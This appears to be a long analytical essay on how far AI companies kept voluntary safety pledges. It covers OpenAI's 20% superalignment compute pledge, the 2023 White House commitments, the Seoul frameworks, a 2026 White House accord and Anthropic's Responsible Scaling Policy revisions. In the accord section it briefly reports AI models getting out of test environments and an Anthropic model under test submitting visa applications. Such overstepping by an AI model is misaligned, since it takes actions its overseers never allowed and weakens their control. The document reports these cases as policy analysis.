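OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post that was also a job advertisement. The post announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" on this problem "over the next four years". It hoped to solve the problem within the same four years. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike took that to mean by mid-2027.

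The words "to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it ordered later did not count. In an August 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Leike said the total included everything OpenAI had access to at the time of the pledge and everything it had already ordered.

OpenAI did not reserve the compute for the new team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", so another group might use much of it to scale up a method that worked.

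The pledge was a promise rather than a forecast. Leike noted that OpenAI had made it voluntarily, and took it as a sign that the company was serious. He also said it would far more than triple OpenAI's investment in alignment. Keeping the pledge would therefore have greatly changed how the company used its chips.

### How much compute was 20%?

Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than it had. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. During the interview, he noted that some people had noticed the pledge covered only compute secured so far, and that the amount might end up small compared with what OpenAI would have later.

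People inside OpenAI weren't sure what the pledge meant either. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune magazine, Kahn (2024) cited a source who said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 deliver an amount of computing C each year and, for illustration, that the company's total fleet doubles every year. Over four years, the whole fleet delivers C + 2C + 4C + 8C, or 15C.

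| Reading of the pledge | Compute for alignment over four years | Share of the four-year total | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original fleet each year | 0.2C | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% of the original fleet each year | 0.8C | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% of the growing fleet each year | 3C | 20% | 20% |

Alignment gets fifteen times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. OpenAI's wording rules out the last row, which is probably what most people had in mind. If the fleet triples every year instead, the four-year total is 40C and the shares in the first two rows fall to 0.5% and 2%.

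OpenAI's actual computing capacity grew quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Its share had been lower a year earlier, when the world total was also smaller.

Growth in OpenAI's computing fleet also makes it easier to delay. Suppose OpenAI plans to deliver 0.8C in total, but gives alignment only 2% of the original fleet in each of the first three years. It then owes 0.74C in the fourth year, which is 74% of the original fleet but only about 9% of the fleet it has by then. Until the four years end in July 2027, nobody outside the company could prove that it had broken its pledge.

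OpenAI had a reasonable case for using most of the compute late. Leike told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and he expected to use the most compute once AI systems could do alignment research themselves. Low use in the first year is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, unless the team was asking for more compute.

### What the team received

According to Kahn's half-dozen sources, the team's compute never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers can request extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget rounds, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the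 decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In April 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at 1–2%. Even under the reading of the pledge that required the least compute, spreading it evenly over four years would have taken 5% of the original fleet from the start. A share of 1–2% is consistent with the pledge only if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute at the end, and none of Kahn's sources described such a plan.

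We can learn more from the refusals than from the percentages. Setting a budget each quarter is discretion in Kydland and Prescott's sense. By late 2023 OpenAI had already received the publicity from its announcement, and researchers had joined the team, but keeping the pledge still meant giving the team chips that other projects also wanted. If Kahn's sources are right, the pledge did little to change how OpenAI's leaders divided those chips.

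The sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting compute. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said that getting compute became harder after this, because Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over it. Another said the problems had been there from the beginning. The first account is easier to reconcile with OpenAI having intended to keep its pledge, but it still implies that the allocation depended on one executive's standing in the company.

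Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. On 17 May, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had written that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

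OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, and moved them to other groups. The team had lasted ten months. A former employee, Rosie Campbell, later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that OpenAI also dissolved her own group, the AGI Readiness Team, at the end of 2024. (The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered her testimony, dates the end of the Superalignment team to the same time, but Fortune had reported it that May.)

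### What OpenAI says in its defence

In a public reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, the approach they described put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds about which safety research was most useful, which would be different from time inconsistency. But although OpenAI had said that its research priorities would evolve, it attached no condition to the 20% in its 2023 post.

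In a letter dated 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend "20 percent of its computing resources" on AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was spending. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company continued to uphold the commitment, and that it had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for a single team. NDTV (2024) reported both the reply and a post in which Altman made the same point. Neither man said how much compute OpenAI had spent.

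The pledge had changed along the way:

| Statement | Share of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

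OpenAI is right that it never promised the whole 20% to one team. The 2023 post and Leike's interview both support this, and Kahn's article overstates the pledge by describing it as a commitment to the team.

The change of purpose is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI said the new team's work came "in addition to" its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. If that product work counts towards the 20%, the company could keep its pledge partly with work it would have done anyway. Even if the broader wording applies, Kahn's sources say OpenAI refused compute to the team it had called its main bet on the problem.

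### Why outsiders could not check

OpenAI's pledge was hard to verify because the company never said how much compute it had secured by July 2023. When Wiblin asked about the 20%, Leike described the amount with an expletive that means "a great deal". OpenAI also published no schedule and no rule for deciding which projects counted, and it named no outside auditor. Although the pledge specified a percentage and a period, employees, journalists and officials had no common standard for judging whether OpenAI had broken it.

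People who worked at OpenAI had reasons to keep quiet. At the time, the company required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose their shares. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares and was changing its paperwork.

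Such agreements weaken a pledge even if the company never enforces them, because they make a breach less likely to become public. The possible breach in this case became public within a year, mostly because a well-known researcher resigned and said why.

### What it cost the company

Researchers reacted most strongly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), and that about 16 remained by August. Those who had left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, another of OpenAI's cofounders. Fortune (2024) noted in September that Schulman had gone to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

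The pledge does not explain all these departures. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons, and his own doubts began before the board crisis. He described people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, and the missing compute was part of that. He also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so OpenAI's alignment research continued after the team ended. A company spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

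Press coverage continued from Fortune's articles in 2024 to the New Yorker's investigation in 2026. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional ...", as quoted by Tech Brew. In response to the senators' questions, OpenAI restated the pledge but gave no figures.

There is no sign that customers or investors punished OpenAI. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the company gives its annualised revenue in 2025 as $20 billion, and Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, gives its valuation that May as $852 billion. OpenAI might have grown faster with a better reputation, but most people who pay for ChatGPT have probably never heard of the pledge.

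Reputation can hold a company to a pledge only if the people who care about a breach have something the company needs. Safety researchers cared, and some left. But OpenAI could lose nearly half of them and still train and sell its models, so the penalty was probably small compared with the value of the computing power.

### Compute for safety in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and its chief scientist both wrote that the company invests heavily in alignment, but neither gave an amount or a share of its compute. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was continuing to invest "aggressively" in alignment research. The following month, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "we invest heavily" in several approaches to alignment.

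The 20% figure in the August post is an estimate of how much compute monitoring adds to the computing it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute that was. Such monitoring might count towards the pledge under the broader 2024 wording. In the example above, the fleet delivers 8C in the fourth year. If OpenAI monitored just C of that, the monitoring would use 0.2C, which is 20% of the original fleet's compute for that year. After several years of growth, OpenAI may be able to meet the 2024 version of its pledge without giving any more compute to the research it promised to support in 2023.

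The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027. To show that it had kept the original pledge, OpenAI would need to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for aligning superintelligence.

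## Pledges made to governments: the White House in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and the 2026 Accord

In July 2023, the month it made its computing pledge, OpenAI also joined six other companies in making promises to the US government. OpenAI alone had written the computing pledge and decided what it meant. A government, by contrast, might check whether companies keep their promises or punish them for a breach. Keeping a promise also puts each company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors have signed the same text. AI companies made two more collective pledges to governments, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026.

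### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House pledge. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The pledge contained eight commitments, with no penalty for breaking them.

The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that trailed GPT-4 could therefore release a new model to which the commitments did not apply. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

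Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

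The average was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies with no such models got full marks |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
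| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
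| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies had promised to store them securely, limit access to staff who needed it and watch for insiders who might leak them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed evidence of two of these three practices, while Amazon and Google each showed evidence of one. The average score is sensitive to individual judgements. The paper's text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, but its detailed table gives Palantir full marks. Using the table's score would raise the average to 23%.

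### What the scores can show

A missing point means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security could score zero on model weights if it published nothing about its defences, and Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken them.

A point also doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. The researchers' automated search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed. To measure the effect of signing, the researchers would have needed scores from before July 2023 and a comparison group of similar companies that never signed. The 52% therefore measures how closely the companies' public record matches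 the pledge, but not how far the pledge bound them.

The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, and Wang and colleagues think the July group did better because its business already fitted the commitments better, rather than because it signed earlier. Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored 37%, below the September average, though it is an unusual case because most of its staff had left for Microsoft in early 2024. The six best scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and were also the companies with the most to publish.

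Vague wording raised some scores. The text included a request for companies to "protect children" but did not specify how. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the commitment.

Elsewhere, the commitments' wording lowered scores. All the signers made essentially the same commitments, so companies that mostly don't develop models still lost points for not describing how they protect model weights. The commitments also contained no test for "empowering" a trust and safety team, so the researchers had to invent one. To get the point, a company had to name the team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

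Companies interpreted gaps in the pledges in their own favour. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards programme for people who find security flaws, but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems.

The 2023 White House pledge to share information probably did less to bring about government testing of Google's and Microsoft's models than whatever changed in 2026. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. Google and Microsoft had made the same pledge but had no such agreement. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, they agreed in May 2026, almost three years after signing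 the pledge, to give the government early versions of their models for testing before release. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the same arrangement at the same time, although it had never signed the White House commitments.

### Seoul and the deadline of February 2025

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. According to Wang and colleagues, the signers included most of the large American labs, xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China.

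This time the pledge had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is an Odyssean promise because a company would have to keep it when it most wanted to release the model.

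The deadline seems to have worked, at least in getting companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs when they signed. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in the same fortnight, in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. By then, ten of the 16 signers had published a framework in some form, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The other six were Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu, IBM, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

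One of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft by the deadline. The draft applied to future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it missed that date in May 2025. In July it released Grok 4, its most advanced model of that summer, with no final framework in force, and it published the finished framework in August. The only consequence was criticism from researchers and campaigners.

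Companies also gave up little by writing these frameworks. Each chose its own thresholds and tests, and publishing the frameworks did not delay any product. Laws have since made such frameworks compulsory for some developers. Companies would give up more by keeping the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, but a company can always avoid reaching that point by judging that its safeguards are good enough.

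The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, allows a rough comparison between labs that signed the Seoul commitments and labs that did not. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+. The top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks before Seoul. Meta, xAI and Zhipu, which signed at Seoul, each got a D. Of the labs that had not signed, DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, also got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. The index covers much more than the Seoul commitments, but its grades show no sign that signing improved the weaker companies by much.

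### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later, when many people had already been using the model.

Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

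Whether Google broke a promise depends on which commitments we apply. In Seoul, companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they apply their frameworks. The Seoul text doesn't mention model cards or set a deadline for publishing this information after a release, so Google has a fair defence under it. The White House commitments are stricter. They call for reports, including the safety evaluations, on all significant new public releases within their scope, with no exception for experiments, though they also set no deadline.

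The episode is one of the few in which keeping a collective pledge had a visible disadvantage. Finishing the report first would have meant releasing the model later, while competitors were launching theirs. Google released the model and published the report afterwards. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Like Google, OpenAI used its own definition of a term to decide what it was obliged to do.

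### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a new set of commitments at the White House on "super intelligence", Trump's adopted term for AI in general. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI. Later reports list Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI.

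The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
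- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirement, though it states that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

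The industry had a large part in writing the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, circulated a draft, and gathered support with Huang's help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign. The accord set no penalties or timeline.

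The signers and officials disagreed about how much the 2026 Accord settled. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described it as a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

Some of what the accord asks for was already common among the signers. In Wang and colleagues' scores for 2024, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia all received the point for using outside red-teamers; xAI was not in the study. The accord's text does ask for more, since an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work has a wider job than a red-teamer who attacks one model. But a company could meet much of the accord by renaming or modestly extending what it already did.

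### What the government has done since

Trump gave the work to a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In its first action, before its first official meeting, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that they acted because an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman.

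Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave the task force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers and set up a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and similar problems early. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

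The accord got its dates on 3 December, after the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
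| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to convene independent board members, as a committee, to check compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, but all the promises are still voluntary. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has announced a roadmap or named an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge the minimum standards because those are internal. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, which is closer to a forecast than a promise. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet every December deadline before anyone has examined any of its controls.

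### Did governments make the pledges more likely to hold?

The clearest benefit came from setting a deadline. Five companies met the one in the Seoul commitments at almost the same time. The White House commitments of 2023 had no deadline, so Google could wait until 2026 to agree to government testing. OpenAI's computing pledge had an end date, but it was four years away. The task force seems to have recognised the problem when it added dates two months after the accord.

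Breaking a pledge to a government could be riskier than breaking one to the public, because a government can regulate, investigate or withhold contracts. But companies that break the 2026 accord seem to have little to fear. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The task force's warning was sterner, but it named no consequence and so barely committed the government to act.

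The threat of regulation could still influence companies' conduct. If they sign pledges partly to keep Congress from legislating, a public failure to honor them would put that goal at risk. The accord mentions future laws, which leaves legislation possible. But the threat gives companies more reason to avoid conspicuous failures than to meet every commitment, and its strength depends on who is in power.

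Officials may also see things that a company won't publish, such as how it protects its weights, but the public then has to trust the officials. On 9 September 2026 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the government's confidential, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If nobody outside can read the rules of a review, a lab that fails it loses no reputation with its customers or staff, and only the government can impose consequences.

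Because the companies had signed a common text, Wang and colleagues could assess 16 of them on the same 30 questions. Nobody could make such a comparison with OpenAI's 20% pledge, since no other lab had made it. But a text that Apple, Palantir and OpenAI could all sign was also less precise. It contained no figure as definite as 20%, and most of its clauses were so loose that a company would have had trouble breaking them.

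Signing together should also make a promise easier to keep, because no signer falls behind another by complying. This works only if the important competitors sign and each can see that the others comply. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord, as did every Chinese lab. In the spring of 2025, Google prioritized its release even though the same Seoul text bound both it and its main rivals.

On this record, a government audience and a near deadline get companies to produce documents and make appointments they might otherwise have delayed. None of these three texts is known to have made a company give up a release or a large amount of money between 2023 and 2026. The accord could do so if an auditor reports that a control has failed on a model its developer is about to launch.

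## Anthropic's commitment to pause training, 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It made this promise on its own, eight months before companies at Seoul made a similar promise to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic revised the policy three times before removing the promise in February 2026. The promise is not known to have stopped any training run.

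### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, then its best model, needed ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would have security that criminals would be unlikely to defeat and that even states could defeat only at significant expense. It would release the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get it to help with catastrophic misuse.

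The policy also described how Anthropic would detect that a model was approaching the line. Anthropic would test its models at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. It aimed to set the warning signs a factor of six below the level that worried it, so that a model just short of a warning sign at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. If a warning sign appeared before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the model had already crossed the line, it would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

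Anthropic's commitment was far more specific than OpenAI's computing pledge. The company said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. In a footnote, it ruled out one obvious excuse by saying that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

The only stated exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would publicly explain why as far as it could. But it could also rewrite the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

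In public, Anthropic and its staff stressed the pause and said much less about the company's power to rewrite the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". When a critic complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reprints that exchange and the recollections of Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast.

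Habryka is a critic of Anthropic and was recalling private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has partly confirmed his account. Thomas wrote in 2026 that many staff, himself included, had presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and said this showed "pretty poor judgement".

### Looser terms before the first test

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but widened the exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traced the change to a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. In 2023 the exception had required a "clearly bad actor" and an imminent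 catastrophe.

Anthropic also reported where it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had added much risk. This account is more candid than the one OpenAI has given of its 20% pledge. But Anthropic responded to two of these failures by relaxing the rules, allowing itself six months between tests and dropping the fixed margin. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

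Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped another promise, made in 2023, to define the ASL-4 tests before Anthropic first trained a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and agreed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

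On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 changed a single footnote, on which thieves Anthropic had to guard against under the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against, for example, a skilled engineer who decided to steal them. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

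Anthropic called this a minor revision, and its reasons make sense up to a point. Its concern about chemical and biological weapons was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. They were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (wording requests to defeat the safeguards) than through theft, and few employees could have stolen the weights anyway.

The timing is harder to explain, because the policy barred Anthropic from releasing a model that needed ASL-3 until it met the standard, and a stricter standard that month might have delayed a release. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic from January 2025, has since said that staff disagreed about what the standard demanded. Some thought it required that even technical employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If they were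 right, Anthropic changed a requirement it could not meet when the alternative was to hold back a product.

### Where the policy changed what Anthropic did

The protections that Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 are the best evidence that the pledge bound it at all. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good case that the model was safe without them, although it had not established that the model needed them.

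Classifiers were the most visible of the new protections. These separate AI systems check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky says they required work from much of the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who could be exempt, and made sure partners who sell access to Claude ran the classifiers too. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy, although he isn't certain the result was worth the effort.

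Anthropic also put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it slow to steal a very large file of model weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

All this comes from people who helped run the policy, and no one can know what Anthropic would have done without it. Anthropic takes some competitors' adoption of similar classifiers as a sign of its influence, but it may also mean that Anthropic would have built them anyway. Still, Karnofsky's account is specific about who had to do what, and he gave it while arguing that the old policy was badly designed. It is reasonable to conclude that the policy made Anthropic do more and act sooner.

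In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at "reasonable costs" to the company, but it did not expect to be able to do the same for the next levels.

### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes the existing ASL-3 protections, and the second includes security strong enough to keep model weights from well-resourced states. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

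| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the full safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Also if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | In general, except when Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

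The exceptions in the last row are all that is left of the commitment to pause. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risks are contained, it will delay until it can show the same. Anthropic judges whether either exception applies, and it warned that it will often lack the information to tell.

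Williams and Freund described this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and might lower them if others were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

In place of the pause, Anthropic offered more information. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it said were not hard commitments. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

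Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

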